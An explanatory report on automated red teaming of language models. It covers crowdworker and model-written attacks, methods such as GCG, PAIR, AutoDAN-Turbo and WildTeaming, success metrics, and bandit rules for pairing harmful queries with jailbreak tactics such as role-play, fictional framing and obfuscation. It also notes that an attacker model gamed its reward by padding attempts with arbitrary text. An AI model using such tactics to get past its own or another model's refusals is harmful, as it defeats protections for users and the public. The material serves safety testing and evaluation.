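# Automated red teaming that learns which harmful queries to combine with which jailbreak tactics

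## How a language model is red-teamed automatically

Red teaming a language model means attacking it on purpose to find prompts that make it produce content it should refuse. The practice came from computer security, where a "red team" simulates attacks on its own organisation's defences. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, but this training leaves gaps. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) recall an early case in which GPT-4 refused a set of harmful requests but engaged with them once researchers had translated them into languages with little training text. A prompt that gets around a model's refusals in this way is called a jailbreak.

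In automated red teaming, a second language model writes the prompts, and a classifier or a third model judges the replies. People still decide what counts as harmful, but they don't have to write thousands of tests by hand.

The most obvious reason to red-team a model automatically is to find failures before the public does. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 (framings that work for many different requests). OpenAI also committed to running automated red teaming continuously after release.

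Red teaming also lets outsiders compare models if every model faces the same tests. The data company Scale AI gave a range of models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

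Developers can also turn successful attacks into training data by pairing each one with the refusal that the model should have given. Jiang and colleagues (2024) released 262,000 prompts with responses for this purpose in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The set includes harmless prompts that look harmful, so that a model trained on it does not start refusing everything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained a dedicated attacker and used its output to train GPT-5.6. That attacker specialises in prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is often in an email or web page that the model reads while working for a user.

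The tests that automated red teaming should produce depend on their use. A fair comparison needs identical tests for every model, while a search before release should target one model's weak points. Training data needs variety, since a thousand versions of one trick probably teach a model little more than a few dozen would.

### From paid testers to model-written tests

Before 2022 the testers were mostly people, and the best-documented human effort was published that year. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used those choices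 to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, which helped make later assistants safer.

About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template again and again, perhaps because they were paid by the task. When reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues called the manual approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale.

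In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model instead of people to write the tests, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, which wrote half a million questions when prompted to list ones that someone might ask a person. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, though almost none of the questions were offensive themselves. Finding so few failures per test would be very expensive with paid testers, but each generated test cost almost nothing.

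Perez and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to raise the rate, rewarding the attacker whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. This brought the rate above 40%, but the questions became less varied. The training had pushed the attacker towards one pattern that worked, and 78% of the questions now contained the same word. This trade-off between success rate and variety has shaped the field ever since.

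They also cautioned that if no test draws out a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk only on the kind of test the attacker model wrote. An attacker model has biases, and its questions can miss whole topics without anyone noticing.

### One pass of the loop

The method of Perez and colleagues had three stages: write a test, collect the reply and classify it. More recent systems add an instruction before these stages and do more with the result. One pass through the system of Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One goes as follows.

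1. The system takes a harmful query and one or more jailbreak tactics and inserts them into a fixed template. The result is an instruction to rewrite the query using those tactics.
2. The attacker model, here an open-weight model named Mixtral, follows the instruction and writes a test prompt. If a filter finds that the prompt has wandered off the topic of the query, the system discards it and starts the pass again.
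3. The target model receives the finished prompt, without the instruction behind it, and replies.
4. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the target failed. Zymet and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.
5. The system records the verdict together with the combination that led to it.

An attempt is one prompt, sent and judged. An adaptive system uses the record from the fifth step to compose the next instruction, while a system that combines queries and tactics at random does not use the record during the run.

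A commercial chatbot is a model plus filters that can block a prompt or cut off a reply, so the target of red teaming can be either the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 directly on the model, without the full set of safeguards, so they measured only one layer of the defence. A prompt that succeeds in such a test may not work against the finished product.

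The judge varies even more from study to study. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). Of these, 39 used classifiers such as Llama Guard, 35 used general-purpose language models with a grading prompt, 14 searched the reply for stock refusal phrases, and only 13 used human readers. Many papers combined several of these methods. Different kinds of judges can disagree about the same reply.

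The loop only requires the tester to send text to the target and get text back, as any customer could. Researchers call this black-box testing. With open-box access, the tester also has the model's parameters and can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the output. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, point out that prompts found this way usually make no sense to a human reader and are commonly blocked by filters that measure how unnatural a text looks. They can also be slow to produce. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that one well-known method took 20 minutes per prompt, even against a small model.

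Black-box testing works on any model with a public interface, and its prompts read like something a person might write. But the tester can't tell how close a failed prompt came to succeeding unless the judge gives partial marks, and the setup above scores each attempt only as a success or a failure.

### What is asked and how it is asked

A restaurant might have a secret sauce and order its waiters never to give out the recipe. When a guest asks for it, the waiter politely refuses. The guest might then claim to be the new cook, who needs the recipe by noon, or ask for a story in which an old chef teaches his daughter to make the sauce. He might also propose a game in which the waiter plays a chef with no secrets, or write his question in a cipher, so that the waiter concentrates on decoding it and overlooks what the guest is asking for.

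The guest wants the same recipe every time. In red teaming, the recipe request is the harmful query, a plain request for content that the target should refuse, and each way of presenting it is a jailbreak tactic. The four approaches match four broad families of tactics: false legitimisation, fictitious framing, role-playing and obfuscation. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, these families accounted for most of the successful attacks that Zymet and colleagues found against one of their targets.

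Perez and colleagues did not need this distinction in 2022, because their chatbot gave offensive replies to undisguised questions. The distinction becomes useful once a target refuses the plain version of a question. Jiang and colleagues define jailbreaking as revising a harmful prompt that currently gets a safe response until it gets a harmful one.

Keeping the query separate from the tactic helps diagnose why a target model fails. If the model fails on one query under five different tactics, the problem is likely the topic, which its safety training may not have covered well. When one tactic works for queries on five unrelated topics, the model is vulnerable to the tactic's framing, and more training examples on any single topic would probably not fix that.

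Combining queries with tactics also multiplies the number of possible tests. Zymet and colleagues started from public lists of 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics. Drawing one query and two tactics at a time gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions.

### A common yardstick

By 2024 researchers had published many ways of attacking models but had no good way to tell which worked best. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the earlier literature. One seemingly trivial difference, the maximum length of the target's reply, could change a method's measured success by up to 30%.

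HarmBench is a fixed list of things that a model should not do, with a fixed procedure for testing them. The list has 510 entries, called "behaviours" in HarmBench and "harmful queries" in this report. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. The researchers wrote the entries from their own summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, leaving out requests that many people would make for good reasons. The entries fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, and harassment. Developers may use 100 entries to tune a method, and the other 410 are for the final test.

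HarmBench includes its own judge, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that Mazeika and colleagues trained further for this task. For copyright violations, they instead use a separate program that checks whether the protected text appears. The judge counts an attempt as successful if the target did what the query asked or clearly tried to, so a malicious program that would not run still counts. The researchers chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill. A high score on HarmBench therefore shows that a model's refusals failed, but it doesn't measure how much damage the answers could do.

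The first HarmBench evaluation ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. No method worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one method. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but the list of harmful behaviors is still in use. Zymet and colleagues tested their system on it in 2026. Some studies use only part of the list, as Jiang and colleagues did with 159 of the text entries, so results reported "on HarmBench" can come from quite different subsets.

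The figure that comes out of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is the share of attempts that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues write it for a single behaviour *y* roughly as follows:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here x₁ to x_N are the test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to xᵢ, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Perez and colleagues got 18,444 offensive replies from half a million questions, an ASR of 3.7%. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, 66 report ASR, though some authors count successful queries and others count successful attempts.

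The formula shows that an ASR depends on the attack method, the target and the judge, so changing any of them can change the rate. The rate can also vary by chance, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a repeated session may not reproduce the rate of the first. They suggest running several sessions and treating the result as a rough estimate.

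A higher ASR is useful because automated attempts, though cheaper than human labour, still take processor time. According to Help Net Security, each experiment by Zymet and colleagues made 10,000 attempts and took 70 to 120 processor-hours, or about 25 to 43 processor-seconds per attempt. A run of that size covers about one in 800 million of the available instructions. Almost any selection will find plenty of failures in a target that fails often, but 10,000 random attempts would find about ten in a target that fails once in a thousand attempts.

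Some combinations are also more promising than others. The guest who poses as the new cook has a believable reason to want the recipe, but the same pose would not help him get another diner's telephone number. With a limited number of attempts left, the system has to choose which query to try next, and with which tactic, based on what the target has refused and answered so far.

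## Inventing new tactics or combining known ones

An automated red-teaming system needs a supply of tactics to choose from. Some systems invent their own attacks by trial and error against the target model. Others combine harmful queries and tactics from existing collections and use the attacker model only to word the resulting attacks.

Inventing new tactics could reveal a weakness that nobody has described before. Combining known ones has the more modest advantage that testers know in advance everything the system might try, so they can later work out how much of it the system did try.

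### Searching for an attack from scratch

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) dates from 2023 and needs open-box access. It attaches a string of characters to the harmful query and changes the string piece by piece. At each step it uses the target's parameters to look for changes that would make the reply more likely to open with agreement, and keeps the best one it finds. The result is usually gibberish, which has high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, GCG's successful prompts had perplexities between about 2,270 and 4,270 on three open models, while prompts written by a language model stayed below 10.

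GCG also has to start again for each query. Jiang and colleagues estimated that generating 30 candidate prompts for a single query would take about 15 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Researchers disagree about whether the strings work on other models. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) credits strings learned on open models with some success against commercial ones. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study in which the strings failed to transfer.

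*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which works through conversation alone and needs no access to the target model's parameters. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the attacker uses the prompt, reply and score to write another version. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is similar, but follows several rewrites at once and drops the weak branches. In both methods each prompt revises an earlier one, so a run can easily stay close to its first idea.

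### Training the attacker

PAIR leaves the attacker model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's parameters after each batch of attempts, making it more likely to write prompts like those that earned a reward. Perez and colleagues expected such an attacker to converge on a single question, so they penalised it for drifting too far from how it wrote before this training. They tried three penalty strengths, and in the run with the weakest, 78% of the questions shared one word.

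To get more varied attacks, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to turn thousands of old human-written attacks into specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then trained the attacker on these goals. In the fullest version, the attacker made several attempts in a row at each goal and received a smaller reward if an attempt resembled an earlier one. To compare only style, the researchers removed the part of each attempt's embedding that encoded the topic. They also penalised length, because the attacker had learned to make its attempts look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

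These attackers were tested on GPT-4 Turbo, and the figures are averages over three training runs. Diversity is measured by the distances between the prompts' embeddings, so a value near zero means the prompts were nearly identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
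| With a bonus for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With generated goals, several steps and a reward for new style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates, including the favorable-looking ones in the bottom row, need careful reading because they count any reply that a general moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that did what the specific goal called for, plain reinforcement learning scored zero, the single-step version with generated goals scored 15%, and the multi-step versions scored 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke any bad reply, regardless of the request they started from.

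In a second experiment, on prompt injection, the multi-step attacker without the style restriction raised the success rate from 2% to 42%, while overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. No general filter could detect whether an injection had worked, so the specific test for each goal was the only measure of success. An attacker can't pass many separate tests with one trick, which probably explains much of the difference from the first experiment.

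*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write a general strategy and another to apply it to a harmful query, and trains only the strategy writer. Like systems that combine known tactics, it separates what to ask from how to ask it, but its tactics come from the model being trained.

Such training struggles when the target refuses almost everything, because an attacker that nearly always fails gets no feedback on what to change. To address this, Liu and colleagues stopped an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy repeated older ones or the rewritten prompt no longer matched the query. They also weakened a copy of the target by training it on harmful text. A prompt scored 0 if it failed on both models, 1 if it worked only on the weakened copy, and 2 if it worked on both. Prompts that failed on the copy rarely worked on the target, so a score of 1 served as partial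 credit.

The later published version of *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates up to 16.63% higher than existing methods. The researchers also tested the variety of the attacks by building defences against the strategies from a first round and then attacking again. On Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, Auto-RT evidently had more strategies left than plain reinforcement learning, since its success rate fell from 56% to 47%, while that of plain reinforcement learning fell from 32% to 20%.

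### A library the system writes for itself

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores what it learns as text, without updating the attacker's parameters. It defines a strategy as any information that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The system starts with an empty library and repeatedly attacks 50 requests, with no restrictions on what the attacker tries. Then it compares pairs of attempts from the log. If one scored higher than the other, another model describes what changed, names and defines the change, and adds it to the library.

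The system indexes each entry by an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the system retrieves the matching entries and prefers those with the largest score gains. If a strategy gained more than 5 points (the system stops at a score of 8.5), the attacker is told to use it directly. For gains between 2 and 5, the system offers several strategies and lets the attacker combine them. If no strategy gained at least 2 points, it tells the attacker to avoid these strategies and look for others.

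The libraries stayed small, with 21 strategies when the attacker was Llama 2 7B, 56 with Llama 3 70B and 73 with Gemma 7B, so a larger attacker model did not guarantee a larger library. The library of 21 still worked when Liu and colleagues reused it with other attackers and targets. Testers can also add tactics that people have devised, at which point the system is partly combining known tactics.

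### Why these searches repeat themselves

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or invent new ones that don't work. The repetition is easiest to explain for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, because their reward is a formula.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Chris Tava trained an attacker model with 14 billion parameters against a smaller target that was itself learning to refuse. The attacker wrote 16 prompts for each query. Each prompt received a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the strength of the push towards or away from it was:

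A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 + a tiny constant)

Suppose two of the 16 prompts succeed. The average score is 0.125, so each success gets a push of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The two successes get the same push even if one uses a new idea and the other copies an earlier successful prompt. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every push is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that query.

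Tava measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same query, relative to the untrained attacker. Diversity ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while success kept rising. In two runs the attacks at first became more varied, and one reached 1.66 before it dropped.

One possible explanation is that the target had learned to block the other attacks. Tava tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) by repeating the training with a target that never changed. The attacks lost diversity sooner. After 12 rounds of updates, diversity was 0.50 with the fixed target and 0.89 with the learning one. After 24 rounds, it was 0.52 and 0.55. A learning target seems to delay the loss of diversity, which also happens with a fixed target.

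From the first round, successful prompts lay closer together than the full set of prompts, so each update probably pulled the attacker towards a smaller region. A new prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded. Late in the run against the learning target, the attacker had largely dropped many other approaches, and between 83% and 88% of its prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for prompts with other openings.

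Tava ran each of these conditions only once and never changed the reward, so the reward is probably the cause, but this hasn't been proven. The pattern does fit Lee and colleagues' claim that most reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the action with the highest reward, even if many others earn almost as much.

Lee and colleagues found it hard to strike a balance by adding a reward for novelty, since the attacker either kept repeating itself or produced varied but useless prompts. They instead trained the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that two equally good prompts should appear equally often. They then collected the good prompts from this stage and retrained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally, which took less than 5% of the total training time.

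*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports on a simpler penalty on attacks that resemble a reference set. The penalty slightly lowered success on the kinds of harm used in training, but it improved variety and success on other kinds of harm. With some settings, including the one that had worked best without the penalty, training collapsed, and the researchers could not explain why.

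GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo don't train an attacker with such a reward, but they can get stuck for related reasons. Each builds its next attempts on what has just worked or nearly worked. Zymet and colleagues also object that attackers that invent their own tactics aren't required to try the ones earlier testers have already found. A safety team may want to know whether its model is vulnerable to a particular known tactic, and it can't learn this from a search that never tried that tactic.

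### WildTeaming: combining tactics from real chats

Earlier attempts to work from known tactics used short lists. According to Liu and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming, which searches a grid of risk categories and tactics, had eight, and another system used 40 persuasion techniques. For WildTeaming, Jiang and colleagues collected thousands of tactics from ordinary chatbot users who had not been asked to jailbreak anything. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes the mining in five steps.

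1. They went through two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and took the conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the reply.
2. They sent these prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer.
3. They read about 200 prompts by hand and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.
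4. GPT-4 reduced every prompt to the plain request behind it, then listed the tactics it contained, with a definition for each one that was not among the 35.
5. A clustering program grouped tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings.

GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics in the chat prompts, or about six per prompt, and clustering reduced them to 5,688 groups. Jiang and colleagues analyzed prompts from other sources the same way, and found 162 distinct groups in 400 prompts from PAIR and 149 in 398 from TAP. These totals can't be compared directly, because the chat collection was about 40 times larger. PAIR's prompts yielded more distinct groups per prompt (0.41 against 0.34), as a smaller sample usually will. The better evidence that users are more inventive is that each of their prompts used more tactics, 6.3 on average against 4.6 for PAIR.

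WildTeaming picks several tactics at random for a harmful query, and the attacker model uses them to rewrite the query. One classifier rejects drafts that go off topic, as in the Capital One system, and a second rejects drafts that have become too mild to elicit anything harmful. After a rejection, the system tries again with new tactics.

The classifiers mainly reduce the number of attempts needed. In a trial on Vicuna 7B, WildTeaming eventually succeeded on 95.1% of the queries with or without them, but it needed an average of 2.5 attempts with both classifiers and 3.6 with neither.

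Jiang and colleagues also used the method to build their training set, WildJailbreak. Besides the harmless prompts, it contains 50,050 plain harmful queries and 82,728 rewritten ones using two to seven tactics each. The tactics come from real users, but GPT-4 wrote the plain queries to fit 13 fixed risk categories, so the range of harms depends on what one model produced for those categories.

### Counting distinct successes

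The usual ASR gives full marks for a query as soon as one attack on it works. A method that finds a single prompt and then repeats it does as well as one that finds five different prompts. Jiang and colleagues therefore allowed each method 30 attempts per query and counted how many *distinct* successes it found. Two successful prompts count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The score is:

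D = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) / 5

Here S₁ is the percentage of queries for which the method found at least one success, S₂ the percentage for which it found at least two distinct successes, and so on up to S₅. Dividing the score by 20 gives the average number of distinct successes per query, with anything above five counted as five. A method that finds exactly one success for every query scores 20.

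The comparison with PAIR used 159 queries from HarmBench. All the target models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't measure how robust current models are.

| Target | ASR, WildTeaming | ASR, PAIR | Distinct successes (D), WildTeaming | Distinct successes (D), PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 96.9 | 95.0 | 87.8 | 62.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0 | 95.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
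| Mixtral | 98.1 | 97.5 | 87.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5 | 88.7 | 65.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

WildTeaming and PAIR are about equal by the ordinary measure, with PAIR slightly ahead on two of the six targets. WildTeaming leads on distinct successes on all six, by between 4.6 and 28.6 points. On Vicuna, it averaged 4.4 distinct successes per query, against 3.0 for PAIR. AutoDAN, an older method that evolves prompts from human-written examples and is separate from AutoDAN-Turbo, scored between 19.4 and 20.0 for distinct successes on the four open models, so it almost never found a second distinct attack. GCG would have taken too long to run 30 times per query.

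In the test, WildTeaming drew all but one of its tactics at random. It always included that one because PAIR's instructions to its attacker also mention it. In a separate trial on Vicuna, removing the fixed tactic lowered WildTeaming's score from 86.8 to 80.5, still far above PAIR's 56.1.

The measure also favors WildTeaming, which starts afresh each time. PAIR revises a failed prompt until it works, so its later prompts naturally resemble its earlier ones. WildTeaming's lead is in variety among attacks on the same query. When Jiang and colleagues compared all successful attacks across all queries, the two methods had almost the same average similarity, about 0.53. WildTeaming's successful attacks did contain more kinds of tactics, with 39 to 61 groups depending on the target, compared with 26 to 30 for PAIR.

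### How many combinations there are

The 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics that Zymet and colleagues used came from this project. (Their count of queries is slightly higher than the 50,050 in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which makes no practical difference.) With one tactic per instruction, the number of combinations is:

50,500 × 13,311 = 672,205,500

With two different tactics it is:

50,500 × 13,311 × 13,310 ≈ 8.9 trillion

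This counts each pair of tactics twice, once in each order. If order doesn't affect the attacker model, about 4.5 trillion combinations remain. Zymet and colleagues rounded both lists down and got "over 8 trillion". Many of the combinations must also be near-duplicates, since Jiang and colleagues found only 5,688 distinct groups of tactics. Using one tactic from each group would still give about 800 billion combinations with two tactics, ignoring order.

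Trying every combination is impractical. At 25 processor-seconds per attempt, the low end of the range for the runs at Capital One, a single processor would need more than 500 years to try the 672 million one-tactic combinations and about 7 million years to try the two-tactic ones.

Even if each attempt combines a query with just one tactic, 10,000 attempts cover only one in 67,000 of the possible combinations. They cover the individual queries and tactics much better. If each attempt draws one query and two tactics at random, 10,000 attempts will use about 78% of the tactics and 18% of the queries at least once, but the chance that they ever pair a given query with a given tactic is only about 1 in 34,000. Random combination can therefore show fairly well which tactics tend to work and on which broad topics, but it will miss nearly every weakness that depends on a specific match between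 a query and a tactic.

### For and against choosing at random

Random choice has a statistical advantage even when it tries only the tiny fractions of combinations given above, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If 10,000 random attempts succeed 9% of the time, then about 9% of all the combinations that pass the filters would succeed against that target and that judge, within one percentage point. An adaptive system can't provide such an estimate directly, because it favors combinations that are likely to succeed.

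A random system also doesn't rely on guesses about the target. It cannot fall into the habit that Tava observed, because past successes don't affect what it tries next. It tries tactics that seem unlikely to succeed, and a few of them may work. It is easy to run on many processors at once, too, because no attempt depends on another's result.

But it is only as free from assumptions as the lists it draws from. A tactic is missing from WildTeaming's collection if no user of two chat services tried it, if the moderation filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply, or if GPT-4 failed to recognise it. Random drawing also favours whatever appears most often in the lists. If a hundred entries describe variants of role-playing and one describes a cipher, role-playing is drawn a hundred times as often as the cipher.

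The main objection to random choice is that it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the system may have recorded that one family of tactics works on a third of fraud queries and on nothing else, but it will still pair those tactics with fraud queries no more often than before. This matters most on a well-defended target, where, as Zymet and colleagues point out, an adaptive system could build on its few successes.

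They add that random combination would become less effective as the lists grow, which is only partly right. A longer list lowers the chance of finding any particular weakness, but it lowers the success rate only if the new entries are worse on average than the old ones. That is likely once a list includes the best-known tactics.

A system that gets better at choosing among 13,311 known tactics still can't use one that is missing from the lists and unlike any combination of the tactics on them. An experiment with WildJailbreak suggests that this matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues trained one Llama 2 model on general data and another on the same data plus WildJailbreak. Adding WildJailbreak cut the success rate of new attacks built by the same method from 71% to 1.7%, but it cut the success rate of a separate set of human-written jailbreaks only from 66% to 14%. Testers who used only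 combinations from the same collection would have underestimated the success rate of the human-written attacks by a factor of about eight.

Combining known tactics is less limiting than it sounds, because the attacker model has some freedom in how it carries out an instruction, and two familiar tactics together may have an effect that neither has alone. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It represents existing strategies as patterns of activity inside a language model, extracts the main components of those patterns, and mixes them into strategies that were not in the original set. It reports higher success and greater variety than earlier methods. Testers can also repeat the mining on newer chat logs to add tactics that users have since invented.

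It is also unclear how much the inventing systems invent. Tava's attacker received no list of tactics, yet in three runs between 41% and 74% of its attacks ended up using hypothetical framing, one of the oldest approaches. AutoDAN-Turbo's self-written libraries held far fewer tactics than the thousands that Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary chats. An inventing system is still, in principle, more likely to find a new kind of attack, and developers who have already trained a model on the public lists have the most to gain from one. But there are many more combinations of known tactics and topics that nobody has yet tried on a given model, and the practical problem there is picking the promising ones.

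## Learning which tactic works best on a target

The simplest learning layer learns only about tactics. It takes the next harmful query from the list and uses the record of past attempts to pick a tactic for it. If one tactic works much better than the others on a particular target, the system should soon find it and use it often.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look the same but pay out at different rates. She can learn about a machine only by playing it, and every coin she spends on a poor machine is one she can't put into a good one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to clinical trials in the 1930s, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which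 treatment is best. In red teaming, the tactics are the machines and each attempt is a coin. The verdict on one tactic doesn't show how the other tactics would have done on the same query.

Exploration means trying uncertain tactics to learn about them, and exploitation means repeating the ones that have worked. A system that only exploits can settle on an inferior tactic. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the worst option is tried first and succeeds twice, its estimated success rate rises above the 50% that the system assumes for untried options. The system then keeps choosing it, and because the estimate settles at around 70%, the system may never try the better options.

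### Regret

Researchers measure how well a bandit algorithm does by its regret, the number of successes it can expect to lose by not using the best option every time. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, defines it as:

R(T) = μ\* × T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here T is the number of attempts, μ\* is the success rate of the best tactic, and μ(aₜ) is the success rate of the tactic chosen at attempt t. Suppose one tactic works 30% of the time and another 10%. A system that alternates between them for 1,000 attempts can expect 200 successes, while using only the better tactic would give 300, so the regret is 100. Without learning, regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A good algorithm makes it grow more slowly, so the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero.

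Regret doesn't account for variety in the tactics tried. An algorithm that used the best tactic for all 1,000 attempts would have zero regret, but the tester would learn nothing about the other tactics. A tester who wants to find all of a target's weaknesses therefore needs more exploration than is optimal for minimizing regret.

### Rules for choosing the next tactic

Epsilon-greedy is the easiest rule to program. With probability 1 − ε, the system picks the tactic with the highest success rate so far, and with probability ε it picks a tactic at random. If ε is 0.1, one attempt in ten is random.

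Epsilon-greedy's weakness is that its random attempts ignore past results. Russo and colleagues imagine one option with 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, another with 400 in 1,000, and a third with 2 in 5. The second option is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. Epsilon-greedy still tries the second as often as the third in its random attempts.

The upper-confidence rule, or UCB, replaces random exploration with a bonus for tactics that the system has rarely tried. It picks the tactic with the highest value of:

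UCBᵢ = p̂ᵢ + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the tactic's success rate so far, nᵢ is the number of times the system has tried it, n is the total number of attempts, and c sets the strength of the bonus. A tactic can score highly because it has worked well or because the system has rarely tried it. Each failure lowers both its success rate and its bonus.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that the guaranteed limit on regret grows more slowly when a system uses earlier results to decide what to explore. Over T attempts, the limit grows roughly as the square root of T, compared with T to the power of 2/3 when exploration follows a fixed schedule, as in epsilon-greedy. With 1,000 times as many attempts, the limit is about 32 times as high, compared with 100 times for a fixed schedule.

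Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a curve for each tactic showing how plausible each possible success rate is. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the curve after *s* successes and *f* failures is the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as attempts accumulate. For each new attempt, the system draws a random number from every tactic's curve and picks the tactic with the highest number. The probability that it chooses a tactic therefore equals the probability that the tactic is the best, given the results so far. In the example of Russo and colleagues, it would choose the three options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time.

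### A worked example

Suppose there are only two tactics. Tactic A has succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and tactic B has failed in both of its attempts. Their curves are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(1, 3), with averages of 0.33 and 0.25.

For tactic B, the chance that the random number is higher than some value x is (1 − x)³. Averaging this over all the values that A's curve might produce gives:

P(B is higher) = (8/12) × (9/13) × (10/14) ≈ 0.33

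So Thompson sampling picks B about a third of the time, even though B has never worked. This is reasonable, because two failures are weak evidence. A tactic with a 30% success rate will fail twice in a row 49% of the time.

B's probability changes quickly as results come in. It falls to 24% if B's third attempt fails and rises to 59% if that attempt succeeds. If B fails all of its first ten attempts while A's record stays the same, the probability drops below 5%.

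Given the same record, a system that only exploits would never pick B. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would pick B 5% of the time, because it chooses at random 10% of the time and half of those choices would be B. With c set to √2, a common choice, UCB gives A a score of 1.00 and B a score of 1.58, so it would certainly pick B next.

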